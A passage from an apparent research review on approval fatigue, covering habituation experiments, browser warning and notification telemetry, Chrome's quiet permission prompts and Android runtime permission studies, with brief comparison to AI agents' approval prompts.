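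The message was new to everyone in the experiment. Each person saw one of four kinds or, as a check on tiredness, a picture of a yellow duck. The effect was largest for a request to use the person's location, which looked most like the score notification. The published odds convert to about 25% of people accepting this request when it came first and 46% when it came after 14 notifications. For a request to install a browser add-on, which looked somewhat similar, acceptance rose from 25% to 39%, though the data are also compatible with no change. Acceptance did not change reliably for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

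People also answered the location request faster, in about 3.1 seconds instead of 4.2. They did not dismiss the duck any faster after 14 notifications than at the start, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence that visual similarity matters is weaker than the evidence for the basic effect. The four messages differed in content as well as appearance, and only about 3% of people agreed to save the program even when that message came first, which left little room to see any change. People also got somewhat faster at answering it. Vance and colleagues treat this as no change, although the difference is statistically significant by the usual threshold. A stricter test would show the same request in two different designs. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have learned where to click, which would be a habit rather than habituation. Either way, a few minutes of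 harmless score notifications nearly doubled acceptance of a location request that people had not seen before.

If this finding holds outside the laboratory, a company that gives all its dialogs a consistent look, as Apple and Microsoft encourage developers to do, makes the important ones easier to miss. The finding also supports the view that when one developer shows a needless dialog, users become less attentive to other developers' dialogs.

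However, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin studied consent pop-ups on websites and found no evidence that frequent pop-ups increase choice fatigue, which is a reason not to assume that every additional request makes people's answers worse. One speculative explanation is that people have already seen so many pop-ups that a few more make no difference, just as people had already habituated to the plain dialog after 22 repetitions.

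### Higher stakes, longer exposure and expert users

Almost nobody in these experiments stood to lose anything by answering badly, so Busse and colleagues added money to the repeated-dialog task in a second study. Participants earned a small bonus each time they clicked through a false alarm and lost their entire accumulated bonus if they clicked through a genuine warning. Everyone received the maximum at the end, whatever they had done. The research involved 1,236 people.

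Money reduced the number of wrong answers, and a larger bonus per click had more effect than a small one. People also became slightly more careful after their first loss, at least for a short time. Repetition and the swipe design still made a difference. These results suggest that habituation and the effort of paying attention both affect how people answer. People seem to try harder when mistakes cost them money, but trying harder doesn't entirely protect them from the effects of repetition. The sums were small, so it is unknown how far the results extend to a lost database or a drained bank account. Answering dialogs was also the participants' main task, whereas in ordinary life a dialog interrupts something else.

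The longest experiment lasted three weeks and showed each person about 70 prompts. By comparison, a study of 40,191 Android users cited by Vance and colleagues found that they received an average of 26 notifications of all kinds per day. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they don't show whether the catch rate would have leveled off near 55% or kept falling. Habituation usually levels off, but the students' refusals were still falling at the end.

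The participants were students or online workers, and only 23% of those in the first Bravo-Lillo experiment said they knew any programming. An expert might spot at a glance a bad request that a student would miss after careful reading, but has probably also seen many more routine requests. No experiment here tested whether the expertise or the exposure to routine requests matters more.

### What novelty is worth

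The field experiment gives the best estimate of how long a changing appearance helps. According to the model, students with an unchanging prompt reached a catch rate of 55% after about 70 prompts. Students whose prompt changed declined more slowly, and would have reached 55% after about 160 prompts if they had continued at the same pace. So changing the appearance roughly doubled the number of prompts people could see before their care fell to a given level. At five prompts a day, that means seven weeks instead of three, which is a useful delay but doesn't prevent the decline. Someone who answers 50 a day would reach 160 in less than four days, though nobody has tested whether the number of prompts or the time elapsed matters more.

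Designers may also need a steady supply of new designs. Vance and colleagues argued from the brain scans that rotating through four simple variations is enough. In the field experiment, though, they prepared 16 and switched to a new set of four every four days to keep the prompts fresh. The evidence for four variations therefore comes from measuring attention over five days, and nobody has shown that four would have stayed effective over three weeks of decisions. An older experiment on visual warnings, by Kim and Wogalter in 2009, gives another reason for caution. According to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, a new design made people more alert, but their alertness dropped again when the old design came back.

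We don't know how much a constantly changing dialog annoys people. Vance and colleagues ran their field experiment for three weeks partly to see whether people would come to dislike the changes, but they report no measure of annoyance, only that the students kept refusing more often than the comparison group. A changing dialog also gives users less chance to learn what the genuine one looks like, which could help an attacker fake it. Users are already bad at spotting fakes, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed with a "Windows" dialog drawn inside a web page.

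Forcing people to read dialogs slows them down. In the repetition experiment, the median participant took 37 seconds to complete the first swipe. Practice cut that to under five seconds, but swiping still added three or four seconds to each dialog, or five to seven minutes a day for someone who answers 100. Retyping takes longer and, as Busse and colleagues note, does not get faster with practice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore preferred the swipe, even though retyping caught more people's attention.

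Friction also deters people from granting harmless requests. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game asked for extra permissions. Making people retype the request cut the share who granted access to all their files from 51% to 7%, but it also cut the share who let the game store an ordinary website cookie from 57% to 23%. The retyping groups had only about 30 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a good part of the apparent gain in safety came from people who gave up on the task regardless of what the dialog asked for.

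These drawbacks matter less if a designer saves the special treatment for a few important requests. Vance and colleagues recommended removing routine alerts altogether and using changing designs for important messages or for new information in a familiar dialog. Their field experiment did not test this approach, because students in the changing group saw a new look on every prompt, whether the request was harmless or forbidden.

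## Browser warnings and permission requests in everyday use

The participants in those experiments were answering dialogs for researchers, but browser makers can observe how people respond to real ones. Chrome and Firefox send usage data, called telemetry, to Google and Mozilla from users who share it. Telemetry records how often a warning or permission prompt appears and what the user does next. It covers millions of people but can't show whether anyone read the message.

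### How often people click past warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured responses to 25.4 million full-page warnings in May and June 2013. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. The click-through rates were:

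| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings, all except Chrome's certificate warning. Security experts at the time commonly assumed that users ignored such messages.

False alarms are one likely reason people click past certificate warnings more often than malware and phishing warnings. Malware and phishing warnings come from a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains, and nearly all of them are correct. A certificate warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner has set up the server badly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning. Someone who clicks past a certificate warning may be right to do so.

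The click-through rate can also change with the sites that trigger a warning, even when the warning's design stays the same. The rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suspect that it rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous one, because users trusted the well-known site and disbelieved the warning.

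Part of the 37-point gap in click-through rates between the two browsers' certificate warnings comes from how often each browser showed them. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue to a site despite the warning, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone turned back from one site and continued to another nine times, Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome 90%. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

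They also found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked past 82% of those. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings, and users clicked past 57% of those. Users dealt with about half of the unknown-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Users who clicked through also generally decided faster than those who turned back.

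This pattern fits habituation but doesn't establish it. Only three common error types can be compared, and they differ in more than frequency. A site with an unknown issuer usually triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate surprises visitors to a site that used to work. Akhawe and Felt also treat the 24-point difference between the two errors as evidence that some users pay attention, since Chrome's warning named the error in its main text. If nobody had read that text or considered which site they were visiting, the rates should have been about the same.

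Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Users of early test versions of the browsers also clicked past several of the warnings more often. However, Linux users ignored Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did. An operating system is a rough measure of skill, but these figures give no reason to expect programmers to heed warnings more than other people do.

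### The claim that users ignore 90% of warnings

Wang and colleagues, whose survey of agent products appears earlier, compare approval fatigue to browser security, where they say users "click through 90%+ of SSL [certificate] warnings without reading them". For this figure they cite a 2022 paper by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, but its title describes a qualitative study of how professional security analysts see the alarms they handle, not how browser users respond to certificate warnings.

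The click-through rates of 90% and above in browser research come from a laboratory. According to Akhawe and Felt, Sunshine and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people looking up information online in 2009. Among Firefox 2 users, 90% clicked through on a bank's site and 95% on a library's site. For Internet Explorer 7, the rates were 90% and 100%. For Firefox 3, which had a newer design, they were 55% and 60%. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue.

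None of the six rates from everyday use comes near 90%. The highest rate for any single error type in Chrome was 82%, and Google's later redesign lowered the overall rate for Chrome's certificate warnings to 38%. Wang and colleagues cite the paper that reports this redesign. The claim that people click through warnings "without reading them" also needs separate evidence, because a click-through rate doesn't distinguish people who read the warning and judged it false from people who never looked.

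### Redesigning Chrome's certificate warning

Google next tested how much of the gap between the browsers came from the warning's design. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven versions and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days. Users clicked past 67.9% of the standard warnings and 56.1% of those that copied Firefox's text and layout. Since everyone was using Chrome, the design accounted for about 12 points of the 37-point gap.

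The real Firefox warning ended with a confirmation dialog that the copy lacked, and 15% of the people who reached that dialog turned back. Adding the dialog's likely effect brings the total effect of design to about 20 percentage points. By this estimate, design explains between a third and a half of the gap.

Most of the individual changes did little. The researchers expected a picture of a face looking at the user to encourage caution, as it does in some psychology experiments, but a policeman's face left click-through at 68.9% and a criminal's face reduced it only to 66.5%. Applying Google's corporate style to the Firefox copy made no difference. An extra click didn't deter people either. Of those who took the first step to continue, 98% also took the second, apparently because most had already decided.

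In a second experiment, reported in *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tested wording and layout separately. They wrote a short, plain warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link for continuing behind a gray "Advanced" link. They call this layout "opinionated design" because it shows which choice is recommended, even to someone who reads nothing.

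Users adhered to the old warning 30.9% of the time. The new text in the old layout raised adherence to 32.1%, and the new text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Each of those figures is based on more than 20 million warnings.

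The lasting improvement is consistent with the laboratory evidence on habituation, because most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, and so little repetition should cause little decline. The result shows that a good design can keep working when the message is rare, but it doesn't show how well the same design would work if the message appeared 50 times a day.

The new warning did little to improve understanding. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues collected 7,537 survey answers about the texts of several browsers' warnings. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker reading the email, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text, so people who saw the new text did about as well as if they had guessed between the two answers. Another question asked what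 a hacker could see if someone ignored the error on Bank of America's site. Only 18% chose bank statements with either text, and most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

The new layout may therefore have raised adherence by making people more willing to turn back from every warning, true or false, rather than by helping them judge the risk better. The researchers couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, so they couldn't measure a catch rate. In signal detection theory, a greater willingness to turn back from every warning would be a change in criterion, with no change in sensitivity. Google accepted this because turning back is the safer mistake, and because more refusals would push website owners to fix their certificates. It also worried that some users wouldn't find the link to continue, though it had seen no complaints.

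### Requests to send notifications

Notifications are messages that can pop up even when a website is closed, and many sites ask to send them as soon as a visitor arrives. Mozilla (2019) reported that Firefox's test version showed about 18 million notification requests in one month. Users accepted fewer than 3% of these requests, and almost 19% led users to leave the site immediately, but users accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone.

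The acceptance rate was even lower in the main version of Firefox. In a later report on the same project, Mozilla counted 1.45 billion notification requests in one month, of which users accepted 23.66 million, or 1.6%. Users clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times. Asking again seldom helped a site, since about 85% of the acceptances came from people who had never turned that site down.

In Mozilla's study, users were much more likely to accept a request if they had just clicked or typed something on the page. Existing users accepted 24% of first-time requests made after such an interaction, and people new to Firefox accepted 56%. Mozilla therefore decided that, starting with Firefox 72, a site could show the full prompt only after the user had interacted with the page. Otherwise, Firefox would show a small icon in the address bar, which the user could click to allow notifications. Mozilla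 also replaced "Not Now" with "Never", so that one refusal would be permanent.

In *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, Harbach (2024) found a similar pattern in 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. Users could allow or refuse a request, dismiss it with an "x", or ignore it and keep browsing. A recent interaction here means a click or key press on the page in the five seconds before the prompt.

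| Request | Recent interaction? | Allowed | Refused | Dismissed | Ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notifications | No | 10.4% | 10.2% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Notifications | Yes | 19.9% | 12.7% | 37.5% | 29.9% |
| Location | No | 9.0% | 6.3% | 30.9% | 53.8% |
| Location | Yes | 27.4% | 9.8% | 34.5% | 28.3% |
| Microphone | No | 60.9% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 9.2% |
| Microphone | Yes | 65.1% | 6.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
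| Camera | No | 66.8% | 5.6% | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| Camera | Yes | 70.3% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 2.8% |

The same people, using the same browser, allowed most camera requests and very few notification requests, although the prompts look alike. If they had answered purely by reflex, the rates would be much closer. People usually see a camera request when they are about to join a video call, so they know whether they want to allow it.

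In a survey Harbach ran alongside the telemetry, 11% of people who had just allowed notifications said one reason was to make the prompt go away, compared with 3% for the microphone. Most people who allowed a request gave at least one sensible reason, such as needing the feature or trusting the site. Harbach also found no substantial evidence that a recent click made people surer why the site was asking. A rule like Firefox's therefore seems to work mainly by removing requests people don't want, and there is little evidence that it helps them think about the rest.

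### Making unwanted requests quieter

In *Shhh...be quiet!*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) analyzed more than 800 million responses to websites' requests to send notifications in Chrome. The average desktop user granted 12% of requests, refused 15%, dismissed 37% and ignored 36%. On Android, where the prompt at the time blocked the page until the user dealt with it, the average user granted 23%, refused 54%, dismissed 19% and ignored 3%.

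Prompts that block the page until people respond seem to lead to both more approvals and more denials. But phones and desktop computers differ in other ways too, so Bilogrevic and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of blocking the page.

The researchers then designed a quiet prompt, which on a desktop computer is a crossed-out bell in the address bar. It tells users that Chrome has blocked notifications, and they can click it to allow them. When a sample of people using test versions of Chrome got the quiet prompt, grants fell by between 79% and 98%, depending on the design. Some of those users probably missed a request they would have wanted, while others may previously have said yes only because the prompt was in the way. The data don't show how many users were in each group, but Google couldn't quiet every request without nearly eliminating notifications.

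Chrome therefore quieted requests selectively, using the quiet prompt on sites whose requests people refused unusually often and for users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. In a ten-day randomized trial with more than 40 million users, the average refusal rate on Android fell from 56.1% to 38.5%, while the ignore rate rose from 4% to 20%. The grant rate fell only from 20.1% to 19.1%. The changes on desktop computers were similar but smaller, with refusals falling from 14.5% to 11.5% and grants from 10% to 9.8%.

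According to the Chromium Blog, sites leave the list once their acceptance rates recover. Chrome kept showing the full prompt to 30% of a listed site's visitors so that it could continue measuring how people answered. This gives developers a reason to ask at a better moment, because they bear some of the consequences of wasting users' attention.

### How Chrome predicts which requests people will refuse

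The first version reached few people. The list of sites covered only 1% to 3% of notification requests, and the rule about three refusals applied to just 14% of desktop users. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Interrupt Me*, describe the machine-learning model that replaced the three-refusals rule. When a site asks to send notifications or learn the user's location, Chrome goes through these steps:

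1. If the site is among those with the lowest grant rates for that permission, Chrome shows its quietest prompt, a small icon with no text.
2. If the user has chosen quieter messages in the settings, Chrome shows the quiet prompt.
3. If the user has seen at least four full prompts in the past 28 days and the model predicts that they are very unlikely to say yes, Chrome shows the quiet prompt.
4. In all other cases, Chrome shows the full prompt.

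The model runs on the user's device and uses only a few signals: the type of permission, the type of device, whether the user has just clicked or typed on the page, how many full prompts they have seen in the past 28 days, and how often they granted, refused, dismissed or ignored them. Google trained it on data from users who had agreed to share their browsing activity, and tuned it so that at least 95% of the requests it picked out would be ones people didn't grant.

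In June 2023, the model decided 43% of notification requests on desktop and quieted 96% of those, or about 41% of the total. It decided 24% of location requests and quieted 81% of those. Users allowed only 1% of the quieted requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99% precision.

That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the quiet prompt is designed to be easy to miss and people can't allow a request they haven't noticed. The training target permitted an error rate of up to 5%, measured on full prompts. If users would have allowed 5% of the quieted requests but allowed only 1%, then four out of five wanted requests were lost. Harbach and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller prompt partly explains the low number of grants.

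Their survey of 13,109 Chrome users, taken while a quieted prompt was on the screen, supports this. About half had not noticed the prompt. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to still allow the site's request, far more than the 1% who did so in practice. Only 40% picked a step that would have helped them reverse Chrome's decision. Yet 84% found the quieting at least moderately helpful, and only 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Most respondents seem happy to let Chrome handle requests they rarely want. However, just over 1% of the people Chrome invited took part, so these opinions may not represent users in general.

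Chrome chooses between different permission prompts, and Google has since extended this approach to permissions that users have already given. BetaNews' *Google is cutting off noisy websites in Chrome* reports that the browser will automatically withdraw notification permission from sites the user no longer engages with. According to the Chrome team, users respond to fewer than 1% of notifications.

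### Which of these an agent's prompt resembles

A certificate warning is rare, fills the page and comes with a recommended answer. Someone who knows nothing about certificates will usually be safe following it, which is why Chrome's layout could improve the outcome without improving users' understanding. A permission request is more common and has no recommended answer. In Harbach's data, desktop users saw about four requests per thousand page loads, even after Chrome had quieted many others.

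An agent's approval prompt is much more like a permission request than a browser warning. It is more like a request for the camera than one for notifications, because the user has started a task and the request is normally a step toward finishing it. People would therefore probably approve most of an agent's requests. The prompt is also harder to ignore, because the agent's work stops until someone answers. The old Android prompt was similar in that people had to deal with it before they could continue.

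Agent prompts are as frequent as permission requests, but they carry some of the dangers for which browsers reserve full-page warnings. Mistakenly allowing notifications brings some unwanted messages, which the user can turn off later, but mistakenly approving an agent's action can let it delete files or send private data to a stranger.

This difference also limits what agent developers can copy from Chrome. Chrome reduces interruptions by predicting when the user would say no, and if it predicts wrongly, the user misses a notification. Users would approve most agent requests, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions has to predict when the user would say yes. If that prediction is wrong, the agent takes an action the user would have refused.

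## Android permissions: asking at installation and asking at the time of use

Google changed Android's permission prompts more drastically than Chrome's. In October 2015, Android 6.0 replaced the install-time list with runtime prompts, one for each kind of sensitive data. iPhones already worked this way.

The older design was itself an attempt to avoid approval fatigue. According to *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), Android's designers chose to ask for permissions at installation because they expected people who saw too many prompts to start agreeing to all of them.

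### The list before installation

Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. When someone pressed "Download" in Google's app store, a second page listed the ones the app requested, under large headings such as "Your messages". Felt and colleagues tested whether people noticed this list, understood it and acted on it.

The researchers first surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people tend to overstate their concern about security, the researchers also watched 25 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without mentioning security. One task was to find a coupon app while thinking aloud. Of the 24 people analyzed for this task, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but skipped it, and ten didn't know it was there. The similar survey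 figure supports this result, but with only 24 people the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

Three of the ten who skipped the permission list said, unprompted, that they used to read it. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about location because so many apps asked for it. About 90% of apps showed a list, so people may well have grown tired of it even though they saw it only once per app. But fatigue can't explain why others had never noticed the list, including two who thought the page was legal terms.

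Understanding was worse than attention. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. The average respondent got 21% of the questions right. The scoring was strict, because people had to pick every correct option and no wrong ones. At least one correct option appeared in 53% of answers. People who said they had looked at permissions did only somewhat better than the rest (30% against 19%).

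Many respondents seem to have inferred what a permission did from the heading it was listed under. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who chose the right answer.

Familiarity with the app didn't help much. In the coffee shop, participants explained the permissions of an app they already used and got 39% right on average. Only 9 of the 25 correctly said whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. To conclude that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that a separate permission for sending texts exists, and then notice that it is missing from a long list. One participant with some Android programming experience got the answer wrong for this reason.

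In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at least once decided against an app because of its permissions. Only five of the 25 people interviewed in the laboratory study could describe such a case, and two of those five understood very few permissions. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and ever canceled an installation because of them.

People learn little from a permission list shown before they use an app, because they can't yet connect the permissions to anything the app does. "Location" might mean finding nearby shops or tracking the user for advertisers. Android's list also appeared after users had chosen the app, and they could refuse a single permission only by giving up the app.

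Felt and colleagues nevertheless advised against letting users choose permissions one by one until users understood the permissions better. They saw more promise in the few attentive users, who could warn others through reviews. Twenty-two of the 25 participants consulted reviews while choosing an app, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

### Why Android can't ask every time

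A phone could show people what an app is doing by asking for permission whenever the app uses sensitive data. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how often it would have to ask. The researchers gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android to use as their main phones for a week. The software logged every request an app made for a protected resource, but the phones still used install-time permissions, so participants saw no new prompts.

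It logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off. Many requests were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection, so the researchers also counted only those that gave an app the person's location, text messages or browser history, or let it send a text. That still left 5,111 a day for each person, over 90% of them for location. If each of these requests triggered a prompt, a phone would show one every 17 seconds, day and night, and someone who took five seconds to answer each would spend seven hours a day doing so.

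At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots taken when an app had requested one of these sensitive permissions, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. In about a third of the requests they wanted to block, they considered the data too private. In about half, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. One participant, for example, couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location.

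Context also affected their answers. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they were using or could tell were running, but 43% from apps running out of sight. When Wijesekera and colleagues modeled people's decisions about requests made while the screen was on, the type of permission didn't improve the model once it included the person, the app and whether the app was visible. So whether someone is willing to share their location, for example, seems to depend on which app requests it and when, rather than on a fixed opinion about sharing location.

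These refusals were hypothetical, and participants may have misjudged what an app needed to work. Some would probably have changed their minds if blocking a request had broken a feature. The 35% is best read as the share of requests that made people uncomfortable, which may be higher than the share they would refuse in practice.

### What one answer at first use misses

As a compromise, Android 6.0 asked the first time an app requested a permission and applied the answer to every later use. If someone lets a map app use their location to find a restaurant, the app can also use it to target advertisements, or read it while the phone is in a pocket. People answer when the reason for the request is often clearest, but their answer also covers situations where they might have said no.

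To estimate how often this goes wrong, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied 131 people for an average of 32 days in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). About once a day, participants answered a prompt on their phones about whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. They wanted to refuse 60% of 4,224 requests. More than half of the 4,224 concerned nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a person's location, so the mix of requests differed from the one behind the earlier 35%.

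The researchers then calculated how often each system would have matched people's answers. The install-time system allowed every request, so it matched only when the person wanted to allow the request. To test asking at first use, they took each person's first answer about an app and a permission and compared it with that person's later answers about the same pair. The table shows the median match rate.

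| Participants | Install-time system | Asking at first use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 25.0% | 84.6% |
| People who refused 10% to 90% of requests (47% of participants) | 44.1% | 64.5% |
| People who refused almost everything or almost nothing (53%) | 6.0% | 93.3% |

The overall figure looks good largely because about half of the participants nearly always gave the same answer, and one question is enough for someone who always says no. People in the middle group considered whether the app was visible, and for them a first answer was wrong more than a third of the time. These mistakes included both allowing access people didn't want and refusing access they did.

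In the simulation, asking once for when the app is visible and again for when it isn't raised the number of prompts from about 12 to 16 per person without improving the match. The relevant context evidently involved more than whether the app was on the screen, and the researchers turned to software that predicts each person's choices.

Wijesekera and colleagues consider 84.6% an upper limit for the real system. The phones in their study showed prompts only for requests that exposed data, while Android 6.0 could also show one when an app merely checked which location services the phone had. Earlier work had found that 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. In such cases, people answer a prompt about a harmless check, and Android later applies their answer to requests for their actual location.

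### How people answer runtime prompts

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) examined real decisions once the new prompts were in use. For six weeks, an app on the phones of 157 people in the United States recorded their permission decisions and often asked for the reason right afterward. Participants refused 16% of 2,676 requests, and about half of the participants refused at least one.

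Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, used a similar method with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, for 30 days each. The participants refused 16.7% of about 36,000 requests, almost the same rate as three years earlier. But that average combines countries with very different rates, such as Argentina at 25% and the United States at 12%. The fairer comparison is between Americans in the two studies, whose refusal rate fell from 16% to 12%. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the two studies also had different participants, who used different apps.

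In the study by Bonné and colleagues, people gave mostly sensible reasons for their decisions, and they could give several for each one. In 68% of grants, they said they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission, and in only 10% they said they wanted the prompt to go away. The most common reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that they could always allow it later, each given in about 40% of refusals.

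Such answers are weaker evidence of careful thought than they look. Someone who tapped "allow" by reflex can easily come up with a good reason a few seconds later, and people who expect to be asked for reasons may start to think harder. But refusal rates, which don't depend on people's accounts of themselves, also varied with the type of permission. Cao and colleagues found that people refused 30% of microphone requests but only 12% of storage requests. As with Chrome's prompts, that difference is bigger than pure reflex would produce.

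When asked right after allowing a request, participants in the 2017 study said 10% of the time that they minded giving the access. At the end of the six weeks, Bonné and colleagues asked about access that apps on participants' phones already had, and participants were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of it. These later questions explained what the access meant, for example that an app with the storage permission could see their photos, and part of the discomfort probably came from learning this for the first time. Asking at the time of use had evidently not solved the comprehension problem that the 2012 study found.

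### Unexpected requests

Cao and colleagues asked people whether they had expected a request. People refused 12.2% of the requests they expected and 26.9% of those they didn't, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as the type of permission and the country. Because the question came after the decision, refusing a request may have made some people more inclined to call it unexpected. Surprise still seems to be a reason people refuse, but far from a decisive one, since they allowed 73% of the requests they hadn't expected.

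People's decisions were more closely related to what they expected at the time of use than to what they had expected at installation. They refused 10.2% of the requests they had predicted at installation and 14.2% of those they hadn't. Their predictions were also poor, since most of the permissions they expected an app to ask for never came up during the study. These results are some of the best evidence that people know more at the time of use.

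### Explanations and timing

Developers can show their own explanation before Android's prompt appears. Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. They conclude that explanations cut refusals by half.

That conclusion is shaky because the study's main figures leave out some refusals. Many explanations have a "Not now" button, and if the user presses it, the app may never show Android's prompt. Cao and colleagues checked the English-language explanations by hand and found 540 such refusals, compared with about 130 counted refusals among the 1,804 explained requests. Including the 540 would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This figure is rough, since an app may show the same person its explanation repeatedly, but it casts doubt on the direction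 of the effect. Apps that explain their requests may also differ from other apps in ways that affect how people answer.

*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence from an experiment in which 473 online workers tried interactive mockups of real apps. Each person saw four requests, one for every combination of timing (when the app opened or when it needed the data) and explanation (present or absent). Explanations raised both grant rates and people's ratings of their own decisions, especially when the request came as the app opened. Asking when the app needed the data raised grant rates with or without an explanation, but improved people's ratings of their decisions only when there was no explanation. This suggests that the context of use and an explanation partly substitute for each other.

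The participants weren't giving away any real data, and a higher approval rate doesn't show that they made better decisions. The researchers had also checked what each app did and written suitable explanations, while real developers can write whatever they like. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations gave the wrong purpose. If false explanations are as persuasive as true ones, explanations could make people easier to mislead.

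Developers also choose when to ask, and many ask as soon as the app opens. Elbitar and colleagues used software to run thousands of popular apps and found 2,569 runtime requests, of which 70% appeared at launch and only 16% came with an explanation. In about half of the explanations, developers said little more than that the app needed the permission. The software couldn't get past login screens and missed many requests deeper inside apps, so the true share at launch is probably lower. Still, a new user who sees a prompt on an app's first screen knows hardly more than someone reading the old list at installation.

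### Limited and expiring permissions

Android 10 later let people limit an app's access to their location to the times when they were using the app. About 11% of the participants in the study by Cao and colleagues had this version, and two-thirds of their location grants used the new option. They refused 17% of location requests, compared with 15% on older versions, so the option seems mainly to have replaced unlimited grants. This is an improvement for people who object to apps using their location in the background, and it doesn't require a prompt each time.

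Participants also said they would have preferred to give temporary access in 24% of the cases where they allowed a request. They wanted this more often when they felt uncomfortable about granting the permission. Android 11 added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera, but the study ended before that version came out, so it doesn't show how people used the option. One-time permission limits the effect of a careless answer, but the app has to ask again, so people who choose it regularly will see more prompts.

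Android 11 also began removing permissions from apps that people haven't opened for a few months. Google (2021) announced that it would extend this to "billions more devices" running Android 6.0 or later, starting that December. Users can turn it off for particular apps, according to the Android Developers Blog (2021). Automatic removal doesn't depend on anyone remembering what they once allowed, and it adds a prompt only if someone returns to an old app. But it can't stop an app that someone opens every day from collecting data in the background.

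People can withdraw permissions in the phone's settings, but they don't do it often. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people made 8% of their decisions there, and 40% of those were withdrawals. That is about two withdrawals a month for every three people.

### How much of the improvement came from timing

Runtime prompts probably do lead to better decisions than the old list. People consider whether the app needs the data, they are more suspicious of requests they don't expect, and they can refuse one permission without losing the app. But Google changed several things at once:

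| | At installation | At first use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user knows | The app's description and reviews | Also what the app is doing, unless it asks at launch |
| What one answer covers | All the app's permissions, about four on average | One kind of data |
| What a refusal costs | The whole app | Often just one feature |

The second and third rows could explain much of the improvement even if timing had no effect. In the simulation by Wijesekera and colleagues, the install-time system matched people's wishes only 25% of the time because it could never refuse anything. A list at installation with a separate checkbox for each permission might have closed much of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one. People also lost less by refusing a request at the time of use, which affects any comparison of behavior. Only 20% of the people interviewed in 2012 could describe ever having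 rejected an app over its permissions, while 49% of the participants in 2017 refused at least one request in six weeks. Many of those who refused in 2017 might have accepted the same permission if refusing it had meant giving up the app.

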